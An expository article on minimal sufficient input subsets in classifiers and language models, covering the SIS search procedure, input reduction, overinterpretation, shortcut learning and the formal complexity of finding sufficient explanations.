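# Minimal sufficient evidence and brittleness in trained classifiers and language models

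## What it means for part of an input to be enough

A machine-learning model can often reach the same decision from a small part of its input as from the whole. Researchers call such a part a sufficient subset. It can serve as a compact explanation because it identifies evidence that was enough to produce the decision. But sometimes a sufficient subset contains nothing a person would count as evidence, which raises doubts about what the model has learned.

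Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) give an example from reading comprehension in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their model, the DrQA Document Reader, takes a paragraph and a question and marks the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question. In one paragraph from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in 1899 so that Tesla can develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly marked "Colorado Springs experiments". The researchers then kept the paragraph intact and removed words from the question until only "did" remained. The model marked the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

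A reader who has the paragraph and only the word "did" cannot tell whether the question is about the experiments, the year, the sum or the investor's name. A correct answer from the model is not surprising, because the paragraph's two sentences contain few possible answers. It is odd, though, that the model was more confident than it was with the full question, since a lucky guess should get a low score.

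### Scores, thresholds and missing features

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a set of labels, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole". It normally gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which the label applies. Du-Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020) explain in *What is AI?*, an introduction for dermatologists, that a low threshold catches more melanomas than a high one but also flags more harmless moles. DrQA is also a classifier if one treats every stretch of the paragraph as a possible label.

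The score can be read as a probability if, for example, the model is right in 91 of every 100 cases that it scores at 0.91. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and Feng and colleagues warn that the confidence of a neural network (a model built from layers of simple adjustable units) is not a robust measure of how uncertain its prediction is.

Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. They usually split one collection at random, so the test examples resemble the training examples in every respect, including accidental ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on, for instance when a clinic with a different camera starts using a skin-lesion classifier. High test accuracy gives little assurance that the classifier will work well after such a shift.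 The one-word question is also a case of distribution shift. Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of Feng's co-authors, told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news outlet, that computer scientists typically train these models only on real questions and real sentences. DrQA was presumably never trained on a question like "did".

A feature is one removable unit of an input, such as a pixel, a word, a sentence, or an image attached to a question. Masking a feature means deleting it or replacing it with an uninformative value. Deletion works well enough for words, but a masked pixel needs a replacement value because the network expects a number at every position. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the feature's average value across the data.

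### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

The 2019 paper by Carter and colleagues also supplies the central definition. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's score on an input *x*, and τ for the threshold. Let *S* be some set of the input's features, and let *x*<sub>*S*</sub> be the same input with every feature outside *S* masked. Then *S* is a sufficient input subset, or SIS, if

*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>) ≥ τ

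and no smaller set inside *S* passes the same test. The first condition makes the subset enough for the decision; the second keeps out passengers. Feng and colleagues use a looser condition for the first part. They set no threshold and require only that the model's answer stay the same.

A toy spam filter makes the terms concrete. The filter flags a message if it contains the word "lottery", or if it contains both "urgent" and "wire". A message arrives with all three words in it, and the filter flags it. These are the ways of keeping some of the three words:

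| Words kept | Flagged? | Status of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| lottery, urgent, wire | yes | sufficient, not minimal |
| lottery, urgent | yes | sufficient, not minimal |
| lottery, wire | yes | sufficient, not minimal |
| urgent, wire | yes | minimal, not smallest |
| lottery | yes | minimal and smallest |
| urgent | no | not sufficient |
| wire | no | not sufficient |

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a rule of this form to distinguish minimal sufficient subsets from smallest ones. A sufficient subset is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing the decision. It is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. Every smallest subset is minimal, but a minimal subset may not be smallest. "Urgent" and "wire" together are minimal, since neither word alone triggers the filter, but "lottery" triggers it alone. Carter and colleagues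 describe the aim of their 2019 definition as a subset of the least possible size, but their formal condition requires only minimality. The table also shows that one input can contain two sufficient subsets with no word in common.

Under the test in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), a single feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the model's output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when that feature is fixed and all the others vary. "Lottery" is therefore sufficient for the spam verdict but not necessary, because the filter would still flag the message for containing "urgent" and "wire". If the filter instead flagged a message only when "lottery" appeared with at least one of the other two words, removing "lottery" would always clear the message. The word would then be necessary but no longer sufficient on its own. *Sufficient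 and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains more generally that a sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the features outside it may matter too.

In the Tesla question, the word "did" is sufficient given the paragraph, but this doesn't show that the word is necessary, or that the model ignores "Tesla", "spend" and "money" when it has them. The full question may contain several sufficient subsets, some of them sensible. "Did" may not be minimal either, because the model might give the same answer when the question is empty.

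Neural networks also differ from the filter because adding a feature can lower their score, whereas adding a word to a message never turns the filter's "spam" into "not spam". With a threshold of 0.85 in the Tesla example, "did" alone reaches the threshold but the full question does not. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* therefore uses a separate term, "super sufficient", for a subset that stays sufficient whichever other features are added. Carter and colleagues look for an SIS only when the full input reaches the threshold.

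Bassan and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take, not only when they are blank. The two definitions agree for the spam filter. They can differ greatly for a network that classifies photographs, because a fragment that is enough to produce the decision against a grey background may not be enough against a busy one.

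### When the sufficient part means nothing to people

A subset that is sufficient under these definitions may or may not be a cause for concern. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call the worrying case overinterpretation. By their definition, a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a label in regions with "no semantically salient features", meaning nothing that a person would recognise as a sign of the labelled thing. This combines a claim about the model, that a small subset is enough for a confident decision, with a claim about people, that they find no meaningful evidence in that subset.

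A small part of an input can be enough for a classifier and also make sense to a person. Suppose a classifier labels a street photograph "stop sign" from the pixels of the four white letters, with the red octagon, the pole and the street all masked. The subset is tiny, but any driver would accept it as good evidence, so the model's ability to use it is arguably a strength. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, suggests checking a self-driving car by finding the smallest subset that its classifier accepts as a stop sign and looking at what it shows. If that subset is a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign.

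The claim that a cue is meaningless to people needs its own experiment. Carter's and Feng's groups both ran one, showing human participants masked images or shortened texts. The result depends partly on who the participants are, since a smudge on an X-ray may mean nothing to a student but a good deal to a radiologist. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) add in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that matching how humans decide is not always the goal, because in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance. A cue that no person uses could in principle be a discovery. If a cue is meaningless to people, that is a reason to suspect it, but showing that it is a bad cue takes further evidence.

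In their experiments, Carter and colleagues use a slightly narrower criterion. They count a model as overinterpreting when patterns that are meaningless to people still carry over to the test set. The requirement that the patterns carry over distinguishes overinterpretation from overfitting.

### Overfitting, adversarial examples and shortcuts

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its particular training examples and does worse on new ones. A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows a different failure. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. An ordinary test set with the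 same layout would miss this failure, although it would expose a network that had merely memorised the training pictures.

Like the position rule, overinterpretation can rest on regularities that hold in the test set, so test accuracy stays high and doesn't reveal the problem. Overfitting, in the narrower and more common sense, lowers test accuracy. But the term's meaning varies across fields. In their glossary, Du-Harpur and colleagues use "overfitting" for a model that does well on data from the same source as its training data and badly on data from elsewhere, which is closer to what happened with the stars and moons.

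Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model changes its answer. When an input is reduced to a sufficient fragment, nearly all of it changes but the model's answer does not. Carter and colleagues stress a second difference, that an adversarial image contains added information while the pixels in their fragments come unmodified from real photographs. But the image as a whole has been modified, since most of it is filler. Feng and colleagues place their shortened questions much nearer to adversarial examples, classing them with "rubbish examples", an established term for degenerate inputs that a person would not assign any label but that a model labels with high confidence. The two groups describe rather similar findings differently, and this matters because the first description places the problem in the data, while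 the second places it in how networks respond to inputs unlike any they have seen.

Shortcut learning is the broadest of the neighbouring ideas. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, as the position rule did. The cue is often easy to see. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had put there when they already suspected cancer. Such cues are common in research data. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs, and warn that models may associate the marks with particular kinds of lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning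 in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, trained a standard classifier on images from the same archive. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones, and the classifier based its "benign" predictions partly on the patches.

People can see a ruler or a coloured patch and, once it is pointed out, understand why it predicts the label. The fragments that interest Carter and colleagues are scattered pixels that form no recognisable object. Shortcuts and overinterpretation overlap more than Carter and colleagues suggest, since they also use the dermatologists' rulers to illustrate overinterpretation, and Geirhos and colleagues count as shortcuts some image patterns that the human eye can barely detect. The definitions still differ: a cue is a shortcut if the rule built on it fails on other data, whereas a decision is an overinterpretation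 if people find no meaning in the evidence for it. A decision based on a meaningless fragment that predicted correctly everywhere would therefore be an overinterpretation, but the fragment would not be a shortcut.

The Tesla example shows only that, on one paragraph, one model needs just one word of the question. Whether this is a concern depends on questions that one example cannot answer. How do researchers find such subsets without trying every combination of features, and how much does the result depend on what they substitute for the missing features? Are the subsets real patterns in the data, or does removing features create them? Do large language models, the much bigger text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, also answer from small parts of their input? Does relying on few cues predict that a model will fail on new data or learn a goal its developers did not intend? How can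 researchers detect this reliance in a large language model, and which training methods reduce it?

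## How a minimal sufficient subset is found

The surest way to find the smallest sufficient subset is to test every combination of features. The three words of the spam message allow only eight combinations, but each further feature doubles the number, and a 50-word message has more than a thousand trillion. In their 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues therefore search greedily, making the choice that looks best at each step and never revising it. Their procedure works on any classifier because it needs only the model's score, but it can miss the smallest subset.

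### The SIS procedure

A model may have several separate grounds for one decision, so Carter and colleagues look for a collection of subsets, no two of which share a feature. They set three criteria, the first two of which are the conditions that define an SIS:

1. Each subset is sufficient.
2. Each subset is minimal: no smaller set inside it reaches τ.
3. The collection is complete: with all its subsets masked, the remaining features *R* fall short, so *f*(*x*<sub>*R*</sub>) < τ.

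The third criterion rules out a collection that lists one piece of evidence and omits another that would have been enough by itself. The search then has three steps, in which masking a feature again means giving it its average value:

1. *Backward selection.* Start from the full input. Try masking each remaining feature on its own and record the score. Mask for good the feature whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every feature is gone, and note the order.
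2. *Rebuilding.* Start from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. The restored features form the subset.
3. *Masking out.* Mask this subset in the original input. If the remaining features still reach τ, return to step 1 with those features only. Otherwise stop.

Suppose an input has four features, a, b, c and d. The model's score is 0.95 if a and b are both present. If they aren't, the score is 0.92 when c is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The threshold is 0.9. The table shows the first backward sweep, which breaks ties by masking the tied feature that comes first alphabetically.

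| Features present | Score without a | Score without b | Score without c | Score without d | Feature to mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | c |
| a, b, d | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.95 | d |
| a, b | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | – | a |
| b | – | 0.3 | – | – | b |

Rebuilding reverses the masking order. Restoring b gives a score of 0.3, and restoring a as well raises it to 0.95, so the first subset is {a, b}. Masking a and b in the original input leaves c and d, which together score 0.92, still above the threshold. The second sweep masks d before c because c alone scores 0.92 and d alone scores only 0.3. Rebuilding then restores c and stops, so the second subset is {c}. Only d is left, and its score of 0.3 is below the threshold, so the procedure ends with {a, b} and {c}.

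The subset {a, b} is minimal because neither feature is enough alone, but it isn't the smallest sufficient subset, because c is enough alone. The sweep masked c first because this didn't change the score, whereas masking a or b would have lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92. Backward selection tends to keep the evidence with the highest score, however many features it includes. Carter and colleagues describe a general case in which a model's score is the highest of several scores, each computed from its own group of features, and a group needs all its features to reach τ. The procedure then returns the groups in order of score, regardless of their size.

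Carter and colleagues' published pseudocode would leave out {c}, because its last line returns every subset except the newest. This must be a mistake, because the collection would then fail the third criterion. The software package seqgra implements the procedure, and its documentation gives a small example in which the code does return the last subset.

Carter and colleagues prefer to work backwards because features often matter jointly. A forward search, which builds a subset up from nothing, would have found {c} at once here, since c is the only feature that raises the score by itself. But if c were missing from the input, adding a alone or b alone would not raise the score, and the search would have to pick its first feature arbitrarily.

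### What the procedure guarantees, and what it costs

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the result. Proposition 1 states that masking any one feature of a returned subset takes the score below the threshold τ. Rebuilding stops at the smallest set on the sweep's path that reaches τ, so the next set on the path, which has one feature fewer, scores below τ. The sweep dropped that feature because dropping it left the highest score, so dropping any other feature instead would also have left a score below τ.

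This is weaker than the second criterion, which forbids any smaller sufficient set inside the subset. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on {a, b, c} and on {a} alone, 0.5 on {b, c}, and 0.3 on everything else. The sweep masks a first because that leaves the highest score, 0.5, so it never tests a by itself. The procedure returns {a, b, c}. Removing any one feature from this set loses the decision, but removing b and c together preserves it. Carter and colleagues therefore describe their procedure as meeting the criteria approximately.

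Masking the whole collection takes the score below the threshold τ, unless the collection already includes every feature of the input (Proposition 2, completeness). This follows from the stopping rule. The procedure has nothing to return when the fully masked input reaches τ. The decision is then a kind of default, and it makes little sense to ask which features of this input produced it.

A minimal sufficient subset is easier to find in models that add up weighted features. The sweep keeps the features with the largest contributions, so the first minimal subset it finds also has the fewest features possible. This does not hold for neural networks in general.

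The sweep continues to the end, even after the score first drops below the threshold, because the score can recover. A pixel that supports a decision when its neighbours are visible may count against it once they are masked, and masking that pixel then raises the score. Carter and colleagues show this on a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with a threshold of 0.7. As the sweep masked pixels, the network's score for "9" fell below 0.7, climbed back above it, and later fell again. Stopping at the first drop would have left a subset with a score of 0.700. The full sweep led to a smaller subset with a score of 0.704, which the researchers also found easier to interpret.

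With *p* features, the first step of a sweep needs *p* calls to the model, the next needs *p* − 1, and so on down to 1, for a total of *p*(*p* + 1)/2. Finding *k* subsets therefore takes on the order of *p*²*k* calls. A graphics processor can run all the trials of one step in parallel, which reduces the number of successive rounds to the order of *pk* but leaves the total work the same. For CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs with 1,024 pixels each, one sweep takes about 525,000 calls, and Carter and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds per image. The method is infeasible for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories, because a single sweep at 299 by 299 pixels takes about four billion calls.

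### Subsets from beer reviews and DNA

Texts are short enough for the full procedure. Carter and colleagues trained a network to read a beer review and predict the writer's aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated a prediction of 0.85 or more as a positive decision. In one review, the writer calls the nose of a barrel-aged barleywine "phenomenal", lists vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, brown sugar, caramel and toffee, and then describes the beer's flavour, finish and feel in the mouth. The procedure extracted three subsets that share no word positions, and each produces a positive decision when the rest of the review is masked. The decision would still have been positive with the first subset masked, or with the first two masked together.

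Three subsets are more than usual, since most reviews yielded one or two. The median subset held 3.9% of the text. In other reviews, "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful" were each enough for a positive aroma rating, and the single word "vomit" was enough for a negative one. A person would accept these short fragments as evidence, so they are not overinterpretation. "Budweiser rice", which was enough for a negative rating, is more doubtful because it identifies a type of beer without describing its smell.

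The procedure can be checked in genetics, where biologists already know the short DNA patterns that many proteins attach to. Carter and colleagues ran it on 422 networks, each of which predicts whether a particular protein will attach to a stretch of DNA 101 letters long. The SIS subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the subsets that other explanation methods selected. For one protein, the two most common subsets were GCTGAGTCAT and ATGACTCAGC, which are the same site read from opposite strands of the DNA. The procedure doesn't require the selected letters to be neighbours, so they are adjacent here because of what the network learned. This matters for interpreting meaningless fragments, because it shows that the search doesn't scatter its selections over the input for every model.

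### Cheaper searches

The simplest way to reduce the number of model calls is to rank the features only once. This method masks each word of the full review separately, sorts the words by how much masking them lowers the score, and restores them in that order until the score reaches the threshold. It takes one call per word, plus the calls made while restoring words. When Carter and colleagues tried it on the aroma ratings, the median subset grew from 3.9% to 5.1% of the text. Rankings from LIME and integrated gradients, two established methods for scoring feature importance, did worse, with medians of 7.2% and 7.7%. In the worst cases, their subsets took up more than 80% of the review, compared with 17.3% for the SIS procedure. A ranking made in advance does not account for how masking one word changes the importance of another.

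*Batched Gradient SIS*, which Carter and colleagues introduced in their paper on overinterpretation, keeps the repeated ranking but needs much less computation per round. A single backward pass through a network gives the gradient for all pixels at once. The gradient describes how fast the score changes as each input value changes. The method uses it to estimate how masking each pixel would affect the score, masks the *k* pixels whose masking should lower the score least, and computes the gradient again for the rest. Rebuilding then restores pixels in blocks of *k*. One sweep needs *p*/*k* gradient evaluations. For an ImageNet photograph with *k* = 100, that is about 900 evaluations instead of four billion model calls. Carter and colleagues processed a batch of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

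The faster method may return a subset that is not minimal and is larger than one from the original procedure. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but masking replaces a pixel outright, so the ranking can be wrong. The method also adds and removes pixels in blocks, without checking whether each one is needed. The final subset is still certain to be sufficient, because the rebuilding stops only when the model's actual score reaches the threshold. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that sells its model as an online service may not provide.

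*Input reduction*, the method behind the one-word Tesla question, uses gradients for the same reason. Feng and colleagues define the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

importance of word *i* = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without word *i*)

Here *y* is the model's original answer. Measuring the importance of each word directly takes one model call per word. The gradient estimates it for all the words from a single forward and backward pass, and Feng and colleagues report that both methods led them to remove the same words. They delete the least important word, recompute the importance of the others, and repeat until the model's answer changes.

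In one published reduction, a paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed is "Broncos". A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, but DrQA still answers Stanford with almost the same confidence. After five more deletions, only "did practice Super?" remains.

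Input reduction has no confidence threshold, so it can accept a deletion that makes the model much less confident. DrQA gives separate confidences for where the answer begins and where it ends. For "Where did practice Super?" these are 0.93 and 0.90, but deleting "Where" lowers them to 0.40 and 0.50. Input reduction accepts the deletion because the answer stays the same. With a threshold of 0.85, it would have kept "Where". The model therefore doesn't always answer reduced questions confidently, although it did for most of those in the study.

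Input reduction also stops the first time the model's answer changes, so it can miss shorter inputs that would bring back the original answer. Feng and colleagues partly make up for this narrow search by using a beam search, which keeps several shortened inputs at once and tries removing any of the few least important words from each. They chose a beam of five because larger ones gave similar results but took more computation. The shortened inputs averaged 2.27 words for reading comprehension, 2.30 for questions about images, and 1.50 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

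For images, one can avoid gradients by removing groups of pixels. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) searches for minimal sufficient views, which are non-overlapping subsets, as in an SIS collection, but only have to preserve the predicted class. The search divides the image into a fixed number of patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It masks each patch in turn, discards the one whose masking changes the score least, and divides what is left into the same number of patches again. The patches therefore become finer as the remaining area shrinks. The search ends when removing even the least important patch would change the predicted class.

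Using more patches makes the search more precise but slower. Finding all the views of one photograph took 0.46 seconds on average with 4 patches, 8.48 seconds with 16, and 41.56 seconds with 32. Fewer patches leave larger views because the search can only remove large pieces. Even with many patches, the search only guarantees that no patch from the last division can be removed, and a patch may still contain pixels that contribute nothing. The search also stops at the first failure, unlike the SIS procedure.

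In a photograph of a cat, Kawano and colleagues found six views, including one with the right eye and the stripes of the face, one with the left ear, and one with the stripes of the body. These are far easier to recognise than the scattered pixels in Carter's images. Part of the reason may be that the models differ, but the search method also contributes, because it removes connected patches and so tends to leave connected patches behind. The network may also have smaller, meaningless sufficient subsets that this search would rarely find.

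*Delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, is a software engineering method for cutting an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. For a classifier, the decision takes the place of the crash. The search splits the features into two halves and masks each half in turn. If the decision stays the same, it discards the masked half and starts again with the rest. If the decision changes both times, it splits the features into twice as many parts and tries masking each of those. It stops when masking any single remaining feature would change the decision. As with the SIS procedure, the result is minimal in this sense but may not be the smallest sufficient subset.

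Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, give an example with eight units of which only 2 and 4 are needed. Masking units 1 to 4 changes the decision but masking 5 to 8 doesn't, so the search discards 5 to 8 after two tests. It can't discard either {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so it tries single units and discards 1. Repeating these steps on {2, 3, 4} removes 3. The search takes eleven tests, whereas a full backward sweep over eight features takes 36. In general, the number of tests for *M* units is on the order of *M* log *M* in favourable cases and *M*² in the worst. Each test only checks whether the decision stays the same, so the method works even if a model reveals its decision but not its score. But it can't distinguish a removal that hardly affects the score from one that almost changes the decision.

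DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues, applies this search to image classifiers. It switches off units near the end of the network instead of removing pixels. By that point, the network has condensed the image into a few hundred or a few thousand signals. Each test reruns only the last part of the network, and a complete explanation took between 1.5 and 2 seconds. DD-CAM turns the surviving units into a heat map over the image. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the overlap between these maps and the areas radiologists had marked was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of seven rival methods reached 0.18. But each unit can depend on a large part of the image, so a small set of sufficient units doesn't identify a small set of sufficient pixels.

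For networks whose last stage adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and state that the result is minimal. This is true only if no unit counts against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute +3, +2 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, so that the lead is 1. Removing the first or second unit would reverse the decision, so both stay. Removing the third raises the lead to 5, so it goes. Either of the other two could now be removed, but the search has already tested them and doesn't test them again.

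### Ties and the choice of search

An input can contain many minimal subsets, and the details of a search determine which of them it finds. In the four-feature example, delta debugging finds different subsets for the same model depending on the arbitrary order of the features. If it receives them as a, b, c, d, it masks a and b first. The score of 0.92 is still above the threshold, so it discards both and ends with {c}. If it receives them as c, d, a, b, it masks c and d first, discards them, and ends with {a, b}. The beam search of Feng and colleagues also often produced several different shortened versions of the same input, all of the same minimum length.

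Ties have a similar effect in backward selection. Carter and colleagues used it to reduce each CIFAR-10 image to 5% of its pixels, and for one network, ResNet20, the remaining pixels clustered along the bottom edge. They suspected that the tie-breaking rule caused this, rather than the network relying more on the bottom of the picture. When many pixels are equally dispensable, the code must choose which to mask, and the implementation in seqgra always masks the first. Code with this rule keeps the bottom rows longest if it numbers the pixels row by row from the top.

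To test their suspicion, Carter and colleagues added random noise, typically about a millionth, to the model's scores so that chance decided between tied pixels. They repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. The surviving pixels now lay closer to the centre. The noise would also have reordered pixels whose scores differed by less than about a millionth, but differences that small are hardly meaningful.

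The search method also affects which pixels are found. On CIFAR-10 images, Batched Gradient SIS found subsets concentrated near the edges, even when it removed one pixel at a time, while the original procedure gave a different pattern for the same kind of network. Carter and colleagues reply that both sets of subsets are valid, because each subset was checked against the model, and that both look meaningless to people. This is a good defence of the claim that meaningless fragments are sufficient, but it doesn't support conclusions about which parts of an image a network relies on. On ImageNet, for example, they found that the sufficient pixels lay mostly along the borders of the photographs, and they inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But they searched those photographs only with the gradient method, which had also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. Running the original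 procedure on the same photographs would help to show whether the border pattern comes from the network or the search method, but each sweep would take four billion calls to the model.

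## What replaces the removed features, and what sufficiency then claims

Every search described so far tests a subset by replacing the other features with something, such as an average pixel or a gap in a sentence, so the result depends on the replacement as well as the subset. A claim that certain features are enough for a decision is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the other features may be. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the claim: the features are enough with one fixed replacement, with every replacement, or with most replacements drawn from some distribution.

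### Baseline, robust and probabilistic sufficiency

Let *S* be the features that keep their values from the input *x*. Let (*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*) be the input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and the rest from a second input *z*. Let *d* be the model's decision, its top-scoring label.

*S* is baseline-sufficient if the decision survives one fixed filling *b*:

*d*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *b*) = *d*(*x*)

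The values in *b* are the baseline values. An SIS is of this kind, but the score must also reach a threshold. For images, its baseline value is usually the average pixel.

*S* is robustly sufficient if the decision survives every filling in some set *Z* of allowed inputs:

*d*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*) = *d*(*x*) for every *z* in *Z*

Researchers also call such a subset an abductive explanation, after abduction, the term in logic for reasoning from an outcome back to something that would explain it. If the subset is minimal, they also call it a prime-implicant explanation. In logic, a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees an outcome but would no longer do so if any condition were removed.

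*S* is δ-sufficient, the probabilistic version, if the decision survives at least a share δ of the fillings from a stated distribution *D*:

Pr<sub>*z*~*D*</sub>[*d*(*z*) = *d*(*x*) | *z*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub>] ≥ δ

The part after the bar restricts *D* to inputs that agree with *x* on the features in *S*.

Suppose a bank's program holds a payment for review if the payment is large and the customer has not confirmed it by phone. Let x1 be 1 for a large payment and x2 be 1 for a confirmed one, so the rule is "x1 and not x2". The program holds a large, unconfirmed payment, which is the input (1, 0). Suppose also that half of all payments are large, customers confirm a tenth of all payments, and size and confirmation are independent. The table shows which subsets of the two features are enough for the decision to hold this payment.

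| Features kept | Enough with baseline 0? | Enough with baseline 1? | Enough with every filling? | Share of fillings that keep the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | 0.45 |
| x1 | yes | no | no | 0.9 |
| x2 | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

With a baseline of 0, {x1} is sufficient. It is not robustly sufficient, because the program would let the payment through if x2 were 1, but it is 0.9-sufficient, because x2 is 1 in only 10% of cases.

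Changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the explanation from {x1} to {x2}. Masking x2 with 0 had no effect because x2 was already 0, and masking x1 with 1 has no effect because x1 is already 1. A fixed baseline hides any feature that already has the baseline value. For instance, replacing pixels with black cannot reveal that a classifier relies on pixels that are already black.

### What a baseline-sufficient fragment leaves open

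The bank would be wrong to conclude from {x1} that its program ignores phone confirmations. Likewise, even if a few scattered pixels on an average background produce a confident "ship", the other pixels of a real photograph could change the decision.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a similar warning about loans in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. An explanation that fits both an approved application and a declined one doesn't explain why the bank declined the second. Robust sufficiency rules out such explanations, at least for applications within the allowed set.

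Showing that a model ignores a feature altogether requires an even stronger condition. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global sufficient reason if, for every input, fixing those features determines the decision whatever values the others take. Any feature outside such a set is redundant. For the bank's rule, the only global sufficient reason contains both x1 and x2.

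*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), measured how often subsets that meet baseline sufficiency are also robustly sufficient. The researchers computed SIS subsets for three image classifiers and tested whether slight changes to the other pixels could alter the decision. The subsets were robust for 22% of images on MNIST, 6% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and none on CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

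This shows that the two properties are different, but it is weaker evidence of what the networks normally rely on. The test looks for the worst possible change, which is how adversarial examples arise, so a network easily fooled by adversarial noise will fail it for most small subsets, including sensible ones. The researchers chose the smaller limit for CIFAR-10 because that network was "not very robust", but it still failed every time.

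### How many fillings to allow

For photographs, requiring a guarantee over every possible filling is too strict. A filling could surround the pixels of a dog's head with a large cat, and a subset that guarantees "dog" against all such pictures might have to include most of the photograph. Izza and colleagues call the often unwieldy size of these explanations an important limitation.

One remedy is to allow only fillings that change each feature by at most some ε from its original value. The explanation then depends partly on ε. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues varied it for their MNIST network, the average subset grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. If changing pixels anywhere in the image by up to ε cannot alter the decision, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels.

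Without this limit, robust sufficiency is a stricter form of baseline sufficiency, because a subset that works for every possible filling also works for a grey one. With it, a subset can pass the robust test and fail the baseline test, because a uniformly grey background usually differs from the photograph by far more than ε.

The other remedy is to accept a share δ below 1, which makes the result depend on the distribution. If customers began to confirm half of their payments, {x1} would fall from 0.9-sufficient to 0.5-sufficient, although the bank's program had not changed. Distribution shift alone can therefore make such an explanation out of date. The distribution must also specify how features occur together. Sampling features independently is convenient, but it can combine pixels or words that never occur together in real data. Such mixtures may also mislead the model, which is a separate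 problem that fixed baselines share.

### How hard it is to find a smallest subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove how hard the search is for ReLU networks, whose units output their weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. Complexity theorists phrase the search as a yes-or-no question about whether a sufficient subset with at most *B* features exists.

| Kind of sufficiency | Difficulty | What it takes to check one proposed subset |
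|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | Run the network on one filling |
| Robust | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | Show that no allowed filling changes the decision |
| Probabilistic | NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard | Work out the share of fillings that keep the decision |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a quick check can confirm a proposed solution. Baseline sufficiency is in NP because one run of the network shows whether a given subset is sufficient. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

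The Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> problem is to decide whether some subset of features keeps the decision the same under every filling of the removed features. Even after guessing the right subset, one must still rule out any filling that changes the decision, which is itself a hard search.

NP<sup>PP</sup> replaces that search with counting. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. A search can stop at the first counterexample, but a count has to cover every case. "Hard" here means that a problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, but has not been proven to belong to it.

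With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 15,504 subsets of five, so testing each subset against one baseline takes 15,504 runs of the model. But each subset leaves 15 features free, which can take 32,768 combinations of values, so testing every subset with every combination takes about 508 million runs.

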